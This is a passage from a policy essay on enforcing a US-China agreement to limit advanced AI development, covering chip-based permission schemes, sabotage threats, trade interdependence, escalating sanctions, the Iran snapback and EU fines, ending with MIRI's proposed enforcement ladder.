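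Each permission has to expire within the response window. With monthly messages, a defector caught just after one arrived could continue for almost a month, which is longer than an intelligence explosion would last in Davidson's figures for 2033. Daily messages would be frequent enough then, but by 2040 they might have to arrive every hour. At that frequency, a broken cable could halt an honest state's economy, so each state would want several independent connections, which would give a defector more ways to forge or replay messages.

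Nobody has deployed such chips on the scale a treaty would need. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie thought developers could have the hardware by 2027. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centers in Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo urges engineers to build verification devices and kits that would restrict existing chips to running finished models. This suggests that much of the work remains. The millions of advanced chips already in use would need such kits or have to be retired.

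Each side would also have to trust the other's switch. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having. A chip that openly gives a rival the power to stop it would be much harder to accept, particularly for military work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that inspectors instead check ordinary chips by monitoring the data that passes between them. This would avoid the argument over back doors, but monitoring can only detect a violation. The other side would still have to control the power supply or bomb the data center to make the owner lose anything.

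Tamper-resistant hardware may also fail when it is most needed. A state has years to study chips it holds, and Davidson warns that it could use millions of AI systems as capable as human experts to search for weaknesses. He proposes that AI developers everywhere block their models from doing this, although people who test the safeguards need to do the same work. Keeping the chips abroad and making them depend on messages is therefore safer than either measure alone. If a defector had a 30% chance of defeating the chip's lock and a 30% chance of keeping the power on by force, it would have a 9% chance of doing both, assuming success at one didn't help with the other.

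### Sabotage without consent

A state can threaten its rival's data centers even if the rival has pledged nothing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the term "mutual assured AI malfunction" for a situation in which any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI leads others to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. They argue that the major powers are already in this situation, because sabotage is relatively easy. To make the situation more stable, they recommend that states agree on a ladder of escalation, build data centers away from cities and make them transparent enough that nobody attacks on a mistaken suspicion.

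This has advantages over an agreed deposit. It needs no host, special chips or treaty, and it can apply to a state that refuses to negotiate. It also covers hidden sites if the other side finds them. Like compute collateral, it can disable the project as well as punish its owner.

By signing a treaty, the American government would have accepted in advance that a missile could hit an American data center in Mongolia, but it would probably treat a missile strike on a data center in Virginia as an act of war by another nuclear power. Sabotage also gives each state a reason to bury its data centers, scatter them or surround them with air defences. A treaty could forbid these protections.

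According to *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, critics have mostly attacked the credibility of the sabotage threat. They argue that an attack risks massive retaliation, that no obvious event would prompt a government to launch it, and that a state close to dominance would accept great risks. The essay argues that this debate overlooks a more basic question: how hard it is to sabotage AI development, which nobody knows. The political problems would be manageable if one drone strike could stop development, but the threat would be empty if it took a land invasion. States with a hosting agreement could find out by switching off a few of each other's data centers every year as a drill. Rivals who rely on sabotage can't run that test without risking the war they want to avoid.

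## Does economic interdependence become a stronger restraint as AI grows?

The United States and China already depend on each other's exports. American arms makers need Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and Chinese AI developers have long bought American chips. If breaking an AI agreement would end this trade, the trade works like a bond that neither country had to post. That bond might also grow by itself, since a bigger AI industry buys more chips, machines and minerals.

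Trade deters a defector only if losing it would be costly and the defector couldn't soon buy the same things elsewhere. The loss must also depend on whether the defector breaches the agreement. Suppose a government sees a 90% chance that its rival will cut off trade if the government breaches the agreement, and a 60% chance even if it complies. Complying lowers the risk by only 30 percentage points, so trade worth 100 deters no better than a bond of 30.

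The two sides should also be about equally exposed. If a cutoff would cost China ten times as much as the United States, Washington would risk relatively little by breaking the agreement, and could threaten China with a cutoff in unrelated disputes. But equal exposure makes violations harder to punish. William Norris, a specialist in economic statecraft at Texas A&M University, argues that economic pressure works only if the state applying it needs the trade less than its target does. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, applies this argument to the United States and China in *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026). Two rivals can't each need the trade less than the other, so where trade would restrain both, each will hesitate to cut it off.

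### Do countries that trade fight less?

Nobody has measured whether trade makes states keep AI agreements, but political scientists have studied for decades whether it keeps them from fighting. *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) uses data on nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. It reports that when both states depend economically on their trade with each other, the yearly chance of a militarized dispute (a threat, display or use of force) is 43% lower than for a typical pair. The chance is 33% lower when the less democratic state is more democratic than in a typical pair, 24% lower when the two states share many memberships in international organizations, and 71% lower when all three conditions hold.

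Peace could also cause trade, because merchants avoid countries that may soon be at war. To address this, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, studied the period from 1962 to 2014, when air freight became cheaper. This increased trade most between countries that were far apart by sea but close by air. From Lithuania to Iraq, a ship travels 14,000 kilometers and a plane less than 3,000. Which pairs of countries gained depended on geography, so their extra trade probably didn't result from better relations. According to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the paper's authors co-wrote, doubling the trade between two countries reduced their chance of military conflict by roughly 30%. A separate test, based on the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, had a similar result. China was among the countries whose risk fell most.

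Older data are less encouraging. Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996), which covers 270 disputes and 14 wars from 1870 to 1938, found that extensive interdependence made disputes more likely and had no effect on wars. Her critics blame the way she measured interdependence. *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (Russett and Oneal, 1999) reanalysed the years from 1950 to 1992 and still found that trade reduces conflict. Like her critics, Barbieri found that trade was most likely to bring peace when the two partners depended on each other, which supports the case for equal exposure.

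Even on the favourable estimates, economic interdependence removes less than half of the risk. That reduction is a large benefit across thousands of pairs of states, but a modest one for an agreement that a single violation could ruin.

The estimates also cast doubt on the idea that fear of losing trade keeps the peace. Oneal and Russett report that a militarized dispute reduces trade between the two states by only 8%. Barbieri and Jack Levy found that states have often kept trading with each other while at war. If an open military confrontation reduces trade so little, a secret training run might reduce it even less.

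### Trade as a way of showing resolve

In *Investing in the Peace* (2001), Gartzke, Li and Boehmer argue that the threat of lost trade may prevent some minor contests but usually fails to prevent a dispute. In their example, two states compete for $100, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting costs each of them $20. Each can expect $30 from a fight, so neither will settle for less. If a fight would also cost each state $10 in lost trade, each would settle for $20, but each could also demand up to $80 instead of $70 because it knows its rival would settle for $20 too. The threat of lost trade makes both states willing to accept less but also to demand more, so they may still fight if neither knows how much the other is willing to lose.

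Under an AI agreement, a government caught in a minor violation might likewise guess that its rival wouldn't give up valuable trade over it, and continue.

James Morrow made a similar argument in 1999. He expected trade to have a modest deterrent effect because anything that discourages one state from aggression encourages the other. In his view, trade helps mainly because states can show resolve by giving it up. If the United States suspected China of cheating, it could stop profitable chip sales, and China would probably take that more seriously than a speech. This would be a useful step before anyone considered destroying data centers, but a state can take it only if it still has some trade to stop.

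Gartzke and colleagues think that investment sends these signals better than trade does, because investors start moving their money as soon as they fear a conflict. In their results, financial and monetary ties between states are usually significantly associated with peace, while trade has a marginal effect or none. If a country violated an AI agreement, investors pulling their money out would be a penalty that no government had to impose. However, China restricts the movement of money across its borders, which limits how fast investors can leave. And they might want to stay if the violation had given a Chinese company the best AI system in the world.

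This theory is also limited to conflicts that arise because states are unsure of each other's strength and resolve, which better signals can prevent. It sets aside the commitment problem that Powell described, in which a state knows its rival well but still fears what the rival will do once the rival is stronger. The difficulty with AI is closer to this commitment problem.

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) focuses on the trade that leaders expect rather than present trade. A state that depends on imports has good reason to keep the peace if it expects them to continue, but a reason to fight while it still can if it expects to lose them. Japan in 1941 fits this well. It bought most of its oil from the United States, and when Washington cut off the supply that summer, Japan's leaders chose to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia before their reserves ran out.

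If Copeland is right, chip exports restrain China only as long as it expects them to continue. Each new restriction lowers that expectation, so China has less to lose by breaking an agreement.

### Who controls the hubs?

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman point out in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks tend to run through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut a rival out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their examples include SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure.

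The AI supply chain has several such hubs. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest features on advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. China dominates the refining of rare earths. An agreement could use the hubs for both of Farrell and Newman's purposes. Their sales records would help inspectors find hidden data centers, which raises p, and cutting off a violator's supplies would increase its losses.

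But the hubs most directly involved in AI are in the United States or in places that rely on it for protection. Washington can slow China's AI development directly by restricting chips and the machines that make them. China cannot realistically get Dutch machines or Taiwanese chips withheld from American companies. It can do serious harm by withholding minerals used in American weapons, cars and electronics, but that would not stop a training run already under way. In the terms used earlier, the American threat is partly a disabling penalty, while China's is mostly punitive.

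### Chips and minerals in 2025 and 2026

The two governments have recently tested these threats on each other. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was widely seen as retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). After Trump raised tariffs in 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and tariffs were at one point heading towards 150%, according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* (2026).

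In late September 2025 Washington issued its Affiliates Rule. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule would extend export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm at least half owned by such companies. On 9 October China announced its broadest controls yet, which added more rare earths and, for the first time, covered goods that other countries make with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States had long claimed similar power over foreign goods made with its chip technology.

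Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea and both backed down. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the terms. China suspended the October controls and its retaliatory tariffs, and promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year through 2028. The United States cut its tariffs by ten percentage points and suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says the United States suspended the rule in return for China suspending its rare earth controls. So a threat to a supply the United States could not replace changed American export policy within a month, which is probably the best recent evidence that interdependence can restrain a great power.

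China gave up less than the American account suggested. The White House said that China's new general licences would in effect remove the mineral controls imposed since 2023, but exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the seven elements controlled since April 2025, according to Global Rift. In May 2026 China promised to address American shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In September the two governments were still working to restore shipments to "appropriate levels", according to The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026). China had also pledged in May to buy at least $17 billion a year of other farm goods, prorated for the rest of 2026. NDTV Profit's *Trump-Xi Jinping Summit* (2026) reports that it bought $3.9 billion in the first seven months of the year.

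When the one-year suspensions were due to end, each side renewed them for only two months, and Washington added new restrictions.

| November 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | Extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January | Extends the suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth controls, and of export controls on 16 US entities, to 10 January |
| 16th–19th | Issues new chip controls and puts them into force | Warns of countermeasures |
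| 24th | | Extends the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January |
| 25th | Announces plans for a 20% tariff on China | |

The new chip controls close a gap through which Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

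China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after Washington released the rule (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). A week later, the ministry extended its suspension of the gallium ban.

China had about as much leverage over American mineral supplies as it had a year earlier, but this time it did not stop Washington from tightening controls on AI hardware. Perhaps the administration cared more about chips than about minerals, or perhaps it guessed that Beijing wouldn't abandon the truce over one rule. Either explanation would worry someone designing an AI agreement, because the penalty was too small in the first case and not credible in the second. China may yet respond when the suspensions run out in January.

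The short renewals weaken the link further. If each two-month renewal has a 90% chance of success, the truce has only a 53% chance of lasting a year. A government that expects to lose the trade anyway has little reason to keep an AI agreement to preserve that trade. The measures are also due to return on a set date however states behave, so complying does not protect a state from them.

### How fast can a defector find substitutes?

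The United States and China have each responded to the other's controls by looking for other suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company's new magnet factory is due to start operating in 2028. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months. The website Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) calls this overly optimistic, since China has 91% of refining and 94% of magnet production, and predicts that Chinese dominance will last until at least 2030.

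Self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing has been a national goal in China since 2020, and Andrade argues that American export controls strengthened China's resolve. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells, though it had not yet produced a working chip. China's sparse orders for Nvidia's H200 also suggest that it is pursuing self-sufficiency.

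Ordinary trade is harder to redirect than these plans imply. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as firms bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. Between 2012 and 2022, 81% of Japanese multinationals in China took some step to reduce their risk, but no more than 20% decoupled. Andrade uses these figures to show that governments struggle to control their own companies. This helps preserve trade, but it also means a government that threatens a cutoff may be unable to carry it out in full.

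Whether dependence becomes a stronger restraint as AI grows depends on how fast AI changes the yearly cost of losing a supplier and the time needed to replace one. AI raises the yearly cost because more of the economy relies on what the supplier sells. It may also shorten the replacement time if AI systems help to design chips, find new materials and run factories. The table uses invented numbers: the yearly cost doubles each year, and the replacement time falls from four years to one. It discounts later losses using the running example's factor of about 0.81 and compares the total with the bond required in that example.

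| Year | Yearly cost of a cutoff | Years to replace the supplier | Total loss | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 49 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 72 | 40.3 |
| 3 | 80 | 1 | 80 | 89.4 |

The yearly cost rises eightfold, but the total loss less than triples, and by year 3 it is too small to deter a breach. If the replacement time had stayed at four years, the total would have reached about 239, far more than deterrence requires. The result also assumes that a breach would always lead to a cutoff and that nothing else would. If a breach raises the risk of a cutoff by only 30 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the trade deters only as much as a bond of 9 in year 0 and 15 in year 1, so it already fails to deter in year 1.

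A government that planned to cheat in three years could also stockpile minerals first, unless the seller rationed its exports. Minerals are vital but cheap in the quantities that high technology uses. The United States consumes around 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, which would cost $40 million even at $2,000 a kilogram. China can ration exports through its licensing system, so the controls that Washington objects to also keep the threat of a cutoff meaningful.

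Chips are harder to hoard because they are expensive and soon outdated, but a buyer keeps the ones it has already installed. Suppose a country's stock of chips is growing by 40% a year when its supplier stops all deliveries. After six months the country still has about 85% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after a year 71%. This would barely slow a defector that needs only a few months to finish its training run. Cutting off new chips therefore reduces computing power much less than switching off installed ones would, and it matters mostly in a long contest.

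Some dependence would outlast these preparations. Lithography machines need spare parts and engineers from their maker, and a chip factory needs thousands of other inputs, many of which come from one or two firms. Replacing all of them would take much longer than replacing gallium. But automation could weaken this restraint too, and a state that expected AI to make it self-sufficient would have the strongest reason to defect just before that happened.

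### Raising the stakes in steps

Two rivals that want to depend on each other more must increase that dependence without tempting either to cheat along the way. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1994) studies this problem for a company that invests each year in a country whose government could seize the output. No court protects the company, and the government leaves the output alone only because it expects to earn more from future investment than it could take now. Thomas and Worrall show that the company does best by investing less than the efficient amount at first and raising it over time, while the government gets most of its reward later.

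Suppose that investment at full scale produces output worth 100 a year, and that the government then receives about 19 a year. With the running example's discount factor, that income is worth 100 on the day it starts, so the government gains nothing by seizing the output. One year earlier, when the government is still receiving nothing, the income is worth 81, so the company can safely leave output of 81 in the country. Two, three and four years before the income starts, the safe amounts are 65, 53 and 43. The company can therefore start at 43 and reach 100 four years later without the government ever gaining from seizure. It could start at 100 if it paid the government 19 a year from the beginning, but it would then give away income worth 100 instead of 43.

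The United States and China could build up their economic ties in a similar way. They might begin with the tariff cuts they agreed on in September 2026, which cover $30 billion of goods in each direction, then add investment later and save the largest benefits for the end. Each country would have more to lose every year and would still want to continue.

However, exposure can't grow very fast under this scheme, because a postponed reward gains value only as it comes closer, at about 24% a year with this discount factor. Ties that started at $30 billion would reach $57 billion after three years, while a temptation that doubled every year would grow eightfold. If governments were more patient, exposure would grow even more slowly, because a postponed reward would gain value more slowly for them, but they could safely start with more at stake.

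The same promised income also has to protect both the AI agreement and the foreign companies' factories. A government that openly breaks the agreement expects those companies to leave, so it may as well seize their factories too. Suppose that the promised income is worth 43, and that breaking the agreement would gain the government 20 more than its other penalties would take away. Companies can then safely leave only 23 of output within the government's reach. Foreign investment therefore helps to enforce an AI agreement only if companies invest less than they could safely have invested without one, but nobody has told them to hold back.

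### Interests that a state treats as existential

Andrade, drawing on Norris, claims that economic pain can never make a state give up an interest it regards as existential. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 supports this claim. Andrade argues that China's response to the chip controls does too, since China had to choose between lasting American dominance in advanced technology and an expensive effort to supply itself. If AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, the American and Chinese governments may both come to regard it as existential.

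The Suez crisis is a less clear case. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, thought that Egyptian control of the canal put Britain's economic survival at risk, and in 1956 he went to war over it. The United States refused to support the falling pound and held up help from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to withdraw, which it did within weeks. One could reply that the canal was never an existential interest, since Britain survived without it. But if an interest counts as existential only when a state refuses to give it up, the claim that states won't give up existential interests is true by definition and can't help predict what a government will do.

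South Korea is a harder case for the claim, because few states have had better reason to fear for their survival. In the mid-1970s it doubted that American troops would stay, and it arranged to buy a French plant that could have supplied plutonium for nuclear weapons. Washington threatened to withhold financing for a South Korean power reactor and to reconsider the alliance, and Seoul cancelled the purchase in 1976. South Korea still cared about its survival, but it decided that American protection and loans were a safer way to secure it than a bomb of its own.

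Economic pressure may therefore change how a state pursues an existential interest, if the state has another way to protect that interest. An AI agreement is supposed to offer one, since each state is safer if its rival also holds back. How well this works depends on how much a government trusts the agreement. Suppose a government rates the harm from falling behind in AI at 1,000 and the harm from losing its trade at 50. The threat of losing trade can keep it in the agreement as long as it thinks complying raises its risk of falling behind by less than 5 percentage points. If it put the added risk at 10 points, it would defect and accept the loss of trade.

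## Are sanctions that escalate automatically actually imposed?

In November 2026 China threatened countermeasures over new American chip controls, but a week later it extended a concession instead. Governments often hesitate to punish because punishing hurts them too, and because both sides may gain by forgiving a violation once it has happened. Automatic sanctions are meant to overcome this hesitation.

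### Why a harsher sanction can be less credible

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 30 by breaking an agreement. The injured state gains 15 by imposing any sanction, because others will then believe its future threats, but it also suffers a loss that grows with the severity of the sanction.

| Sanction | Violator's loss if imposed | Injured state's cost | Injured state's net gain | Imposed? | Violator's net gain from cheating |
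|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff | 10 | 3 | 12 | Yes | 20 |
| Chip embargo | 40 | 10 | 5 | Yes | −10 |
| Full trade embargo | 100 | 40 | −25 | No | 30 |

Only the chip embargo deters cheating. The full embargo would hurt the violator most, but the violator expects nobody to impose it and keeps the whole gain of 30 from cheating. If a treaty imposed the full embargo automatically and the injured state couldn't stop it, cheating would leave the violator 70 worse off overall.

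However, the two governments can always agree to end the embargo. It costs them a combined 140, so a settlement that ends it early can leave both better off, and a violator that foresees this has little to fear. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin ask which punishments players would still carry out if they could renegotiate. They require that the players' strategies never lead to a situation that both players would trade for another that the same strategies can produce. A permanent end to cooperation fails this test because both players would rather go back to cooperating.

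A punishment can survive renegotiation if the injured state does better during it than under normal cooperation. Suppose two states each get 3 a year if both comply and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 5 and leaves its rival with 0. After a violation, the violator complies for one year while the injured state races, and then both comply again. The injured state gets 5 that year instead of 3, so it won't agree to skip the punishment. The violator gains 2 by cheating but loses 3 the next year, a loss worth about 2.4 at the running example's discount factor of about 0.81. It also accepts the punishment, since refusing would gain it 1 now but delay its return to 3 by a year.

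For AI, this would mean letting the injured state train forbidden systems for a year, which would create the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. A payment from the violator would give the injured state a similar reason to insist on the penalty, but it would also give that state a motive to make false accusations.

Scott Barrett applies the same test to treaties in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argues that countries can usually sustain either a demanding agreement among a few members or a weak one among many, because a large group would rather renegotiate than harm itself to punish one member. The Montreal Protocol partly avoided this problem by restricting trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Members had an interest in enforcing the restrictions because production would otherwise have moved abroad.

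Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. This penalty looked automatic, but the country had to carry it out itself, and it could first bargain for an easier target or leave the treaty. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Its environment minister said staying would have cost about C$14 billion.

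### The snapback against Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed hesitation by making sanctions return unless governments agreed to keep them lifted. Normally, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto new sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, once a party to the deal complained of significant non-performance, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the old sanctions lifted. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

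The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but 13 of the other 14 Council members did not accept that it still had the right. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered it at the end of August 2025. According to Ynetnews' *UN sanctions on Iran reinstated following failed nuclear negotiations*, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions. The sanctions came back on 27 September and include an arms embargo, a ban on enriching uranium and a freeze on Iranian assets abroad.

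The mechanism worked as designed, but only after a long wait. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and the three European governments waited six years to trigger the mechanism because they hoped to save the deal. They acted about seven weeks before the snapback was due to expire. The return of sanctions was automatic once the process began, but starting it was a political choice, and the governments that had to make that choice had the usual reasons to delay.

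The EU restored its own sanctions within days of the snapback, while Russia said it would not enforce the UN measures, as Daily Tribune's *UN sanctions snap back on Iran after nuclear talks collapse* (2025) reports. China kept importing Iranian oil, which the UN measures do not ban. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), Russia and China consider the snapback illegal and hold that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to terminate.

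The snapback also revived a Security Council committee to oversee the sanctions and authorized a panel of experts to monitor them. But Russia and China rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed in April 2026, and the committee could not work because Council members had not agreed on a chair. The National reports that on 17 September, 11 members voted to extend the panel's mandate for another year, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. France is now studying other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team of willing states, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*.

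The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal reversed the effect of the veto for one decision, so that a veto would restore UN sanctions rather than block them. They left the ordinary veto in place for the decisions that followed. An AI agreement with a snapback would also need the parties to appoint and fund inspectors and officials before any dispute began.

Iran did not return to compliance. It has kept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors away from the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and it has not accounted for its enriched uranium, according to The Straits Times' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?*. The last known stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Asharq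 Al-Awsat's *معاهدة حظر الانتشار... ما الذي يلزم إيران؟* (2026) reports that the vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and that concrete measures are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The Indian Express' *Iranian politicians push for nuclear treaty exit* (2026) describes a withdrawal bill from March 2026, during American and Israeli attacks. Members of parliament later registered ten such proposals, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. Kommersant reports that in November the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament could pass a law very quickly once the leadership decided to leave, but the leadership had not yet decided to.

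It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the snapback. Iran had been bombed three months before the sanctions returned and was at war again the following spring, so it had stronger reasons than an arms embargo to shut out inspectors. Still, an AI agreement can't count on a snapback to reverse a violation. At most, the snapback will restore a penalty despite objections from the violator's partners, some of whom will then ignore the penalty.

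### How the EU fined nobody

The European Union's budget rules have escalating penalties on paper. Governments are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. In 2003 France and Germany broke this limit, and the other finance ministers let the procedure against them lapse. After the debt crisis, the EU tried to make penalties harder to avoid with new rules in 2011. A euro country that strayed from the budget rules could first have to deposit 0.2% of its GDP, on which it would earn interest. If its deficit became excessive, it could lose the interest, and if it still failed to act, the deposit could become a fine. Persistent offenders could be fined up to 0.5% of GDP.

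The EU also reversed the voting rule for most of these steps. Once the European Commission recommended a penalty, it took effect unless a qualified majority of governments voted it down within ten days. As with the snapback, the violator's allies now needed votes to stop the penalty.

In July 2016 EU finance ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to reduce their deficits. A fine of 0.2% of GDP would have cost Spain about €2.2 billion and Portugal about €360 million. The Commission recommended a fine of zero, citing both governments' requests and the difficult economic situation, and the ministers accepted this in August. The voting rule made the Commission's recommendation hard to block, but the Commission was free to recommend no fine. It had also given France extra time earlier, "because it is France," as its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, told a journalist.

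The EU did impose fines in two related cases, on Spain (about €19 million in 2015) and Austria (about €27 million in 2018), because regional authorities had misreported their finances. Perhaps these fines were easier to impose because they were small and the facts were fairly clear.

A 2024 reform made the fines for excessive deficits smaller too. They are now at most 0.05% of GDP per half-year, and a country keeps paying until it takes effective action. For an economy of €1 trillion, the first payment is at most €500 million instead of €2 billion. Smaller fines should be more credible, for the reason the payoff table illustrates, but they take two years to add up to the old 0.2%. That delay may be acceptable for public debt, which grows slowly, but a secret AI project could succeed much sooner.

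### Daily penalties from a court

In the EU, the Court of Justice, rather than governments, decides whether to impose a penalty. If a member state disobeys a judgment, the Court can order it to pay a fixed sum for every day until it complies. It first did this in 2000, ordering Greece to pay €20,000 a day over an illegal waste dump in Crete. Greece paid about €5 million and closed the dump the following year.

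In October 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges, as the Court had previously ordered. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money, eventually more than €500 million, from EU funds due to Poland. The Polish parliament abolished the chamber in 2022. The Court judged this only partly sufficient and in April 2023 halved the daily penalty, which ended about six weeks later. The penalty may have contributed little to the chamber's abolition, because the Commission was also withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery money at the time.

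In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay a lump sum of €200 million, plus €1 million a day, over its treatment of asylum seekers. Viktor Orbán's government refused to pay, and the Commission again deducted the money. A year later Hungary had still not changed its policy. The daily penalties for that year came to €365 million, less than 0.2% of Hungary's annual output, which a government can bear if the policy wins it votes.

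The Commission did collect these penalties, because it already held money it owed to the violator. The United States and China receive no such payments from a common budget, so a daily penalty on either would have to come from a deposit. The total also grows at a constant rate, so it would fall behind a gain from violating the agreement that doubled every year.

### How often do sanctions work?

The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. In the 1990 edition, they judged that sanctions had succeeded in 40 of 115 cases since the First World War, or 35%. They rated how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, each on a scale from 1 to 4, and counted a case as a success if the product of the two scores was at least 9.

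Robert Pape reviewed the same 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes. He concluded that, of the other 35, 18 were settled by force, eight never led the target to concede, six were not economic sanctions and three were unclear. This reduces the success rate to about 4%.

Pape counted successes to test whether sanctions can replace force, whereas Hufbauer and his co-authors wanted to know whether sanctions help, possibly alongside other pressure. The second question is also relevant if an AI agreement has military action as its last resort. In the 2007 edition of the Hufbauer study, sanctions succeeded in about half of the attempts to obtain a modest policy change but in only about a fifth of the attempts to disrupt a military adventure. These figures are discouraging for AI agreements, because abandoning a program that might bring dominance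 would be more than a modest change.

Daniel Drezner argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that counts of imposed sanctions leave out the most important cases. A government that expects to give in usually does so while sanctions are still a threat, so the sanctions that take effect are mostly aimed at governments that have already decided to resist. In his data on American economic diplomacy, threats that ended a dispute before sanctions took effect produced larger concessions than sanctions the United States imposed.

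Studies that count only imposed sanctions miss the cases where the threat was enough. Suppose 100 governments face a threat of sanctions, and 60 back down. If imposing sanctions on the other 40 makes 14 of them back down, such a study would find a success rate of 35%, although the policy worked in 74 cases. For example, in 2017 the EU Court told Poland to stop logging in the Białowieża forest or pay at least €100,000 a day. Poland stopped and paid nothing, so a list of the Court's fines would leave the case out.

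An automatic sanction that has never been imposed may therefore still be deterring violations, but only if potential violators expect it to be imposed. After 2016, euro countries with large deficits had less reason to expect this.

Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), gives a reason to expect less from threats of sanctions between the United States and China. Rivals who foresee more conflict are quicker to sanction each other but concede less, because each fears that a concession will strengthen the other in the next dispute.

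### A ladder that ends in force

The most detailed set of escalating enforcement steps for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility.

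| Step | What may happen | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The accused state acknowledges it and explains itself | Any member | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors enter a suspected site | Executive Council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours |
| Finding of a violation | More monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions | Executive Council | None |
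| Protective action | Sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, military strikes | Any member with credible evidence | None |

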